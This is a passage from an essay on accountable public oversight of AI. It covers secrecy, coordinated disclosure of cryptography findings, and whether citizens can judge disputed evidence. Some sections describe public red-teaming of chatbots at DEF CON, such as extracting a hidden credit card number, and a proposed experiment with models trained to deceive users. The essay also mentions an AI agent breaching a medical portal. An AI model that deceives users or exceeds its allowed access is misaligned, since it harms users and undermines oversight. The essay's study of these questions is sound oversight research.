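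Habermas may have overestimated how much echo chambers isolate people. Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues reviewed the research for the Reuters Institute in 2022 and found that echo chambers are much rarer than people assume. His point about editing is stronger, and it matters for AI risk because researchers and companies often announce results in a post with one striking chart. The post can spread without the model version, the number of runs or who paid for the test. If somebody finds an error the next day, most people who saw the chart may never see the correction.

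Posting also lets people without connections publish a result without asking an editor or a company. A forum could keep this advantage by giving each finding a permanent page with the full report, the funding and every reply. It would ask authors to link to that page whenever they post about the finding, and to announce corrections from the account they used to announce the result.

Ownership of the platforms is harder to deal with. In 2025 xAI, which scored 14 out of 100 for transparency, merged with X, a social network where people discuss xAI's models. The merger is a good reason to keep the permanent record elsewhere, though it is not evidence that anyone at X suppresses criticism.

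### What would make critics less dependent

Habermas argued in 1962 that freedom of speech could no longer mean only freedom from state interference, because a few large organisations dominated the means of being heard. Citizens also needed guarantees that let them take part in public debate. The same reasoning applies to AI models, because the freedom to criticise a model is of little use to people who cannot test it.

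Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI research in 2024, under which companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and not to close their accounts. Malicious users would also claim to be researchers, so an independent body could register testers in advance and hear appeals. The safe harbor would help people with ordinary accounts most, but it would not give anyone access to an unreleased model. A law would protect testers better, because a company could withdraw a voluntary promise.

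Employees may be the only people who know what a company has left out. Since January 2026, California's whistleblower law has protected employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's AI transparency law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not give them a general right to tell the press, and it does little for an outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement or an employee worried about a serious but smaller harm.

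AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to choose and pay evaluators. Unusually good evidence for this approach comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists describe it in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). For a random selection of factories, the new system assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

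The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the pooled money achieved alone. Rechecking smoke from a chimney is also easier than rechecking whether a model deceives people. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence than exists for most proposals about AI oversight, and the cost is modest. $12 million a year would pay for 20 to 40 basic audits of AI companies at the price Brundage and colleagues guess.

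An evaluator's contract could fix a publication date before testing starts. The company could ask to remove details that would help an attacker, and an arbitrator would settle disagreements, but nobody could hold back a result because it was embarrassing. A public register of tests would help enforce these terms. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005, partly so that others can notice when the results never appear. A forum on AI risk could also require registration and list every test whose report is overdue.

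Pooled funding and a right to publish would probably help evaluators most, because evaluators would no longer fear losing the next contract and the company could not veto their report. Neither would make an unwilling company open its models or logs. A regulator needs a legal power to demand information, as the European Commission has, to compel that access, and even then the public may not see the evidence.

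## Whether some findings should be debated in private

Some evidence about AI would be dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model weakened an encryption method, for example, would also help attackers. A forum that publishes everything cannot discuss such a finding in detail, so experts may have to debate it in private or not at all. Habermas's history of the public sphere offers a precedent, since some of the earliest groups met in secret.

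### The secret lodges

In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, Habermas explains that Masonic lodges and many German table societies kept their discussions secret for protection. Absolute rulers governed in secret and claimed the sole right to judge public affairs. People who met as equals and judged by argument threatened that authority, so reason "itself needed to be protected from becoming public". In his account, secrecy let people practise this kind of discussion before it was safe to hold in public.

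Once an open public existed, many societies became fairly easy to join. They gave up their ceremonies of brotherhood because members now took equality for granted. The lodges stayed secret after they no longer needed to be, and they turned into exclusive clubs.

Lodge members were hiding from a ruler who could punish them. The nearest equivalents in AI are employees who fear dismissal and outside testers who could lose access to a model. The lodges are a good precedent for letting such people compare findings in private, but not for a private meeting between an AI company and a security agency. That meeting is more like the ruler's own council, because its secrecy can shield the stronger party from criticism. It may also protect the public from criminals and hostile states, but that is a separate justification for secrecy.

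### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a way to judge such justifications. He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the rule behind it) is "incompatible with publicity". For instance, a large state cannot announce a rule of absorbing its small neighbours, because they would unite against it.

Habermas treated Kant's principle of publicity as the link between politics and morality. Rulers had long regarded secrecy as a normal tool of government, but the principle required them to act on rules they could defend before a reasoning public. Kant imagined an ideal public, so a ruler could apply the principle alone. Habermas wanted other people to check the rules in real debate.

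The test allows some secrets because it applies to the rule, not to each action taken under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia but can announce that they keep such dates secret. An AI company could likewise tell everyone that it withholds methods of attack until people have had time to protect themselves. It could hardly announce that it withholds whatever embarrasses it, because people would then stop trusting it when it withheld something.

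Almost any secret can pass the publicity test if its keeper describes the rule vaguely enough, and passing does not prove that a rule is just. The test is more useful against governments that keep their policy of secrecy itself secret. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could sometimes make an otherwise wrong act right, and that people should keep this opinion fairly secret too. If a government followed his advice, citizens would not know about the policy and so could not object to it.

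### How an audience changes the argument

The political theorist Jon Elster argued that an audience improves debate even when the speakers are selfish, an effect he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers cannot openly defend a policy on the grounds that it benefits them, so they have to offer reasons that appeal to everyone, and they look opportunistic if they later drop those reasons. Some may even come to believe the reasons they give.

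An audience can make debate worse. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, compared the American convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of noisy galleries. James Madison, a delegate to the American convention, thought secrecy had left members free to change their minds, whereas public commitments would have made them feel bound to keep their positions. Elster recommended that constitution writers combine private committees with public debates of the whole assembly.

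Simone Chambers, another political theorist, argued in 2004 that publicity pushes speakers to give better reasons, and reasons that people unlike them could accept. But it also tempts them to please the crowd with shallow or manipulative arguments. In private they may argue more seriously but for narrower interests. An engineer might admit in a closed meeting that a safety test was badly designed, which few would do in front of reporters. A manager at the same meeting might argue for an early release because a delay would hurt sales, but would need a better reason in public.

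### What researchers have measured

Jürg Steiner and three colleagues tested such claims in *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004). They scored speeches from parliamentary debates in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. Coders rated each speech on how fully it justified a demand, whether it appealed to the common good, and how respectfully it treated opponents and their arguments. Speakers gave fuller justifications and appealed to the common good more often in public sessions, but they were more respectful in private committees.

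These results fit both sides of the argument, but they do not isolate the effect of secrecy. Committees are smaller than full sessions, and their members know the subject and one another better. Committees also often meet before the parties have settled their positions.

Steiner and his colleagues also studied the confidential committee that settles disputes between Germany's two legislative chambers. Better discussion there was associated with more unanimous decisions, but not with decisions that did more for the worst-off. In *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, the political scientist John Ferejohn accepts that experts sometimes need closed sessions to make effective policy, but warns that such sessions can harm the interests of people outside them.

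Evidence from the US Federal Reserve may be more relevant to a panel of AI experts. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that verbatim transcripts of their meetings existed and that the public would be able to read them after about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that, even with this delay, members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) studied the same change with software that tracks the topics of speeches. They also found that newer members conformed more, but prepared better, and the benefit seemed to outweigh the loss.

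Privacy does not always make people more selfish. The political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to the common good even in private, and referred to their own interests more in public. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues in *Secret Government* (2021) that legislators should deliberate in private, but only if outsiders can hold them to account and the participants are chosen in a special way. His view seems sensible on this evidence, and the conditions matter at least as much as the privacy.

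### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began private talks with the US government about their models' progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), at least three companies reported much faster progress than they had expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly asked the companies to pause the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted a small team, working closely with it, to do any further research.

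Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited Reuters' sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had.

On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat". Readers had little basis for reconciling the two statements.

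Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm or mention a pause, and they withheld their methods and the exact timelines of their discoveries.

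The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had responded to the government's announcement the day before with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially while people need time to respond, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives expert attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on trusting her. The joint statement cites her article with approval, which is awkward if both companies had stopped the research.

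Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because a bank can replace its encryption without knowing exactly how the old kind fails, and the government had already recommended a replacement. Hiding the dates is harder to justify. Without even rough dates, nobody can check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", though exact dates might hint at how difficult the weaknesses were to find. Months of silence also do harm, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption fails.

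The NSA has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers Americans may also help it read foreign messages. According to Geo News, the agency is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. Some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the work instead.

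An older case supports both men. In 1974, IBM researchers designing what became the US Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They made their own design resistant to it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, so the secret lasted about fifteen years. But designers elsewhere did not know to guard against it, and Biham and Shamir used it to break FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987. Rediscovery would probably be much faster now that several companies have models capable of such work.

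VandeHei calls the government's handling of the findings "smart, proactive thinking". He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". Disclosing that these reviews happen would not obviously undermine them, so the purpose of this extra secrecy is unclear.

### Secrecy with a deadline

People who find flaws in software have long faced a similar problem, and many now follow coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the software's maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker repairs the flaw in time, the team usually waits 30 days after the repair before publishing, so that users can install it. In 2025 the team also began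 announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw.

The deadline for publishing a flaw puts pressure on a software company that would rather do nothing. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

Without an agreed deadline, the two sides may end up in court. In 2012, three researchers told a chip maker about weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops thieves from starting a car without its key. They planned to publish nine months later, but Volkswagen persuaded an English court to stop them. Their paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed. The court had reason to worry about car thieves, but drivers had to wait two more years to learn how weak the protection was.

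Encryption needs longer deadlines than ordinary software. A company can repair a program and send customers the new version, but a mathematical weakness in an encryption method can't be repaired, so every bank, hospital and phone maker has to switch to a different method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, so a first review could happen then. Some findings, such as a new way to make a dangerous pathogen, have no good remedy. For those, the deadline should prompt a new decision about secrecy rather than automatic publication.

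### How a closed forum could stay answerable

A closed forum should meet four conditions. Coordinated disclosure comes much closer to meeting them than the cryptography talks had by 6 December 2026.

| Condition | Coordinated disclosure | Cryptography talks |
|---|---|---|
| Known membership | The finder and the maker, sometimes with a coordinator | Two companies confirmed their part; the press reported Google's |
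| Stated reason | The maker needs time for a repair | To avoid helping attackers; no reason for hiding the dates |
| Time limit | Often 45 or 90 days | None announced |
| Later public record | A technical report | None promised |

Publishing the members' names and employers would let outsiders see who benefits from secrecy. The forum should also include someone whose job is to argue for disclosure. The US court that approves secret surveillance used to hear almost only from the government. After the public learned that the court had approved the mass collection of Americans' phone records, Congress created a panel of outside lawyers in 2015 to argue the other side in important cases.

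The stated reason should identify the harm that publishing each withheld item might cause. "National security" is too vague, because it could justify hiding the method, the dates and the names. When the time limit expires, people outside the forum should decide whether to renew it, because the lodges' history suggests that members of a closed group may grow fond of its secrecy.

The later record should include the arguments, the votes and any dissent. Given what happened at the Federal Reserve, it would be wise to publish the arguments first and the speakers' names some years later, but while people can still question the speakers. Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention of 1787 appeared only in 1840, when every delegate was dead.

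A forum could also publish a digital fingerprint of its records on the day of each meeting, to guard against later rewriting. Robert Hooke used a simpler version of this idea in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram. He revealed the solution two years later, which proved that he had already found the law when he published the anagram.

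## Whether lay people can judge disputed evidence about AI

A closed panel can publish its arguments a few years later, but this helps only if readers can tell a good argument from a bad one. In the 1920s, two American writers disagreed about how much ordinary citizens can judge.

The journalist Walter Lippmann had written propaganda during the First World War and knew how easily it worked. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that modern affairs are beyond any citizen's ability to judge, and that nobody, including him, had time to form a worthwhile opinion on every question a government faces. He wanted specialists to advise officials, and the public to step in only occasionally to back one side or the other.

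Lippmann left the public one test that suits disputes about AI well. When the facts are obscure, he wrote, people can notice which side is less willing to submit its whole claim to inquiry. Such reluctance is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that side wrong, since a company that refuses to release its logs may have a good reason, as with the encryption findings.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), but he thought that experts who lost touch with the public would serve the interests of a few. He argued that citizens needed to be able to judge "the bearing of the knowledge supplied by others upon common concerns", but did not need the skill to carry out investigations themselves. He compared the public to someone wearing a tight shoe, who knows where it pinches even though the shoemaker knows better how to fix it.

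The disagreement arises partly because judging evidence about AI can mean different tasks: finding a fault in a chatbot, deciding whether to believe an expert's account of a test, or deciding how much risk to accept. A person may be good at one and poor at another. Researchers know a fair amount about how lay people find faults and which risks they accept, but much less about whether they believe the right experts.

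### Finding faults

In August 2023, AI companies let visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, attack their chatbots to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described the event for the White House as the first public one of its kind. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces such public tests partly to military and computer security, and partly to the way technology companies enlisted users to help moderate content.

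TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that each participant in the challenge had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model. The 21 tasks included getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a landmark or get a sum wrong. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 that they thought had succeeded. Judges accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%.

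ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates that varied a lot by task: 76% for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information. Participants submitted only the conversations that they thought had worked, so the figures are closer to a measure of how often their accusations were upheld than of how often the chatbots made mistakes. More than half of the accusations about legal information were not upheld.

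Four of the tasks, including the legal one, required a falsehood that anyone could check on Wikipedia, so the participants and the judges had the same evidence, as the art critic and his public did. Visitors to a hackers' conference are also an unusual sample of the public, although, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, the organisers brought in 220 community college students and others whom such events tend to leave out. The companies also had some part in the analysis. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that the final report had authors from Google and Cohere, whose models were among those tested, though they described their work as independent.

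Personal experience matters more than technical skill for finding some faults in AI models. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups tried to make language models produce harmful output. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, and another 14 were ambiguous. They also found the work draining, which organisers should plan for. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that in late 2024 more than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four models, in English and Asian-Pacific languages. An expert who does not speak the language would miss most of what these testers were looking for.

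Researchers who attended the DEF CON test and interviewed 28 people involved in red teaming distinguish two uses for the public's findings. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve its product, while deliberative feedback helps citizens discuss how the technology affects them and who should control it. A contest to make an image generator misbehave produces mostly instrumental feedback. A 2024 event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, where people explored how AI might affect Black life, produced more deliberative feedback, and DEF CON produced a mix of the two. One student liked the idea of shifting power towards communities but worried that companies were there to collect data. Interviews like these are evidence of what people hoped for and feared, but not of how often developers fixed anything.

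DEF CON's 2024 follow-up event was more like a real dispute. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how participants looked for flaws that were missing from a model card, a short document on what a model is supposed to do, and a panel of judges ruled on their reports. *To Err is AI* (2024), written partly by staff of the Allen Institute for AI, which supplied the model, lists the work of judging the reports among the main difficulties. The organisers also provided ombudspeople to help participants discuss their reports with the institute. A forum on AI risk should do the same, because an outsider with a sound complaint may not know how to argue with a developer. But the model was open, so the institute did not have sole control of the evidence.

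### Weighing testimony

The public usually learns of a finding about a closed model through somebody's testimony. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies provide the closest thing to a test of how lay people weigh such testimony. In a deliberative poll, a broad sample of people answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer, and its members write recommendations.

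In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab polled 1,545 people on how chatbots should treat their users. The participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, countries that Meta chose. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) compares them with 1,108 people who answered the surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussion. The polling company YouGov had first interviewed 16,344 people, so fewer than one in ten took part. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education, but this cannot correct for any unusual interest in AI among the participants.

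An advisory committee checked the briefing, which gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose by 4 percentage points in Brazil and 9 in Spain. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. It is encouraging that they could become more positive about AI and accept a sound criticism of it in the same weekend, but nobody tested whether they would notice a false claim in the briefing.

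*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people voiced in discussion predicted how the group's opinion would shift, and that the link was stronger when they justified their statements well. Novel arguments had no such advantage, which is evidence against the fear that the most surprising speaker wins. However, a speaker can argue well from a false number. In the invented dispute over whether a model deceives its users in 2.3% or 0.2% of conversations, both sides had good reasons for their figures.

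A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland illustrates how hard it is for members to judge the briefing they are given. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered. The organisers then picked 40 in a draw weighted partly to correct for the volunteers' higher level of education. The assembly met for four days in November 2025. A professor from the centre, which is part of a technical university in Lausanne, gave the introduction to AI. The assembly also heard from a digital policy group and two members of parliament.

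By the end, members viewed AI more favourably and rated the neutrality of the university's team at 9.8 out of 11. They also proposed long-term funding for AI research and named the university as a possible recipient. This does not prove bias, because 57% of initial survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies to do so. But members could not rate speakers the organisers had left out, so the high neutrality score is weak evidence that the briefing was balanced.

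Courts have much more experience asking lay people to decide between rival accounts. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in about 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided. The judges agreed with the jury in 78% of cases, and they disagreed no more often when they considered the evidence difficult. Judges can be wrong too, and few of those trials depended on anything as technical as an AI evaluation. Jurors also have help that a citizens' assembly on AI usually lacks. Lawyers cross-examine the experts in front of them, and a court can order a company to hand over its documents.

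*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, would give lay people a larger role. It starts from a promise that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company or government. They call for a witness that every side finds credible, and propose a global citizens' assembly. Rivals would find it harder to accuse a random sample of humanity of favouring one company. But the assembly's members would still depend on the evaluators to tell them what had happened inside the companies, and their independence would not correct any flaws in the evaluators' tests.

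### Deciding which risks to accept

People need less technical skill to say which risks they are willing to accept. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in another Stanford poll, this time with six companies including Meta and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. Developers can learn from such answers what would change people's minds, but testers still have to determine whether the safeguards work.

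*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes a division of labour along these lines. Assemblies would say what society values and how much risk it accepts, and could agree in advance what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that work requires speed and sometimes secrecy. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether the institutions had acted legitimately. This is mostly convincing, but the review would again raise the problem of testimony. An assembly could hardly judge whether OpenAI behaved properly after its agent breached the Australian Medicare portal without deciding whose account of the breach to believe.

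So far these exercises have had little visible effect on policy. In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people considered AI in health care over the last four months of 2024 and made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). A parliamentary committee then called for a full citizens' assembly on AI (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). In June 2026 the committee's vice-chair was still pressing the government to set one up (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

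Colorado might have offered a better test, because it already had an AI law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the state's AI Act, with control groups for both. A state working group later approved a framework for changing the act, according to Government Technology. That does not show that the poll influenced the framework, and nobody had promised that it would.

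AI companies have made no such promise either. Landemore recalls in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, written by a small internal team with advice from a few outside experts and the model. OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme and so is not hostile to the idea, thinks OpenAI never came close to using these methods at the scale it could.

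Claudia Chwalisz, who promotes citizens' assemblies professionally, is more sceptical. In DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she objects that the companies set the agenda and treat the results only as advice. Some of their exercises also screened out people who knew nothing about AI, much as the old venues admitted only the educated. Companies can learn a lot from such exercises but should not present them as public consent.

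### Software that looks for common ground

A forum could reach many more people if software did some of the mediating. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might endorse, and another predicts how each member would rank them. Members then rate the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it. The study involved 5,734 people in Britain, and participants preferred the software's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

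The makers of the Habermas Machine named it after Habermas because, as they put it, he had proposed that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions. Critics reply that Habermas did not think a debate has to end in agreement. In his theory, people who argue sincerely assume that agreement is possible, but they may never reach it. Users of the Habermas Machine address their comments to the software and never answer one another, so nobody has to defend a claim in public. Parties, unions and campaign groups, which normally argue over such questions, have no part in the process.

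This criticism is particularly strong where the facts are in dispute. A group that had to find common ground on the 2.3% and 0.2% figures might agree that the model "sometimes" deceives people and that more testing would help, without getting any closer to knowing which figure was right.

Later systems let people take part without being present. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where an AI agent interviews its user and then joins debates on the user's behalf. Users can correct anything their agent has written. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates among 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on interviews, so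 the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a forum that counted opinions written without consulting users as independent would make the mistake Goldman warned about with experts who merely repeat a colleague.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that AI agents could represent people in decisions that rest on information that companies and governments cannot easily share. For instance, a citizen's agent might read a developer's confidential logs and reveal only its conclusion. The citizen would then have to trust the agent, which might run on a model from the company under examination. In simulated debates over safety budgets, agents gained influence when their users told them to write at greater length or cooperate less, neither of which makes anyone more likely to be right. Most of the 746 people in the main experiment preferred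 to take part themselves.

### An experiment with hidden evidence

None of these exercises required lay people to settle a live dispute in which one side held the evidence. Participants mostly judged briefings that organisers had chosen, on questions with no known answer. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes an option that comes closer, in which panels of citizens would contribute to scientific reports on AI. The panels would see real evidence, but nobody could score their judgment, because the experts might not know the answer either.

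A proper test needs disputes whose answers the researchers know. They could train 20 small models, half of which deceive users more often than an agreed limit. For each model, one team would play the developer and have all the training records and logs, while a rival team would play the critic and have only an ordinary user account. The developer's team could withhold records but not forge them. Panels of ten lay people would each consider one model, in one of three versions of the experiment, and estimate the probability that it was over the limit. The developer's team would earn a bonus if the panel concluded that the model was within the limit, and the critic's team would earn one if the panel concluded that it was over.

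| Version | What the panel receives |
|---|---|
| Briefing | A balanced summary by the organisers, as in most deliberative polls |
| Hearing | Both teams in person; the panel can question them, request records and see every refusal |
| Hearing with an inspector | The same, plus a report from someone who has read the records but sometimes misses the fault |

With four panels for each model in each version, the experiment would need 240 panels and 2,400 people, slightly fewer people than Meta's poll and its control group had together. If 60% of panels reached the right answer after briefings and 80% did after hearings, an experiment of this size would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

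The cases in which the inspector is wrong would be the most informative. A panel that believed every inspector would do well as long as most inspectors were right, so the researchers should leave clues in the bad reports. For example, one inspector might have accepted money from the developer, and another might never have asked for the logs. The researchers could then count how often panels noticed the clues. A group of AI researchers should judge the same disputes, to show how much technical skill helps.

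The experiment would also show how well Lippmann's test works. Before it began, the researchers could set a crude rule, such as treating a model as over the limit whenever its developer refused more than a third of the panel's requests. If the rule did better than the panels, a forum could publish the refusals instead of paying for hearings.

Students playing a developer for a bonus have far less to lose than a company with a product to sell, so the real case would almost certainly be harder to judge than the experiment. If lay panels succeeded in the experiment, that would be only modest evidence that they could handle a real break-in, while if they failed, it would be stronger evidence that they could not.
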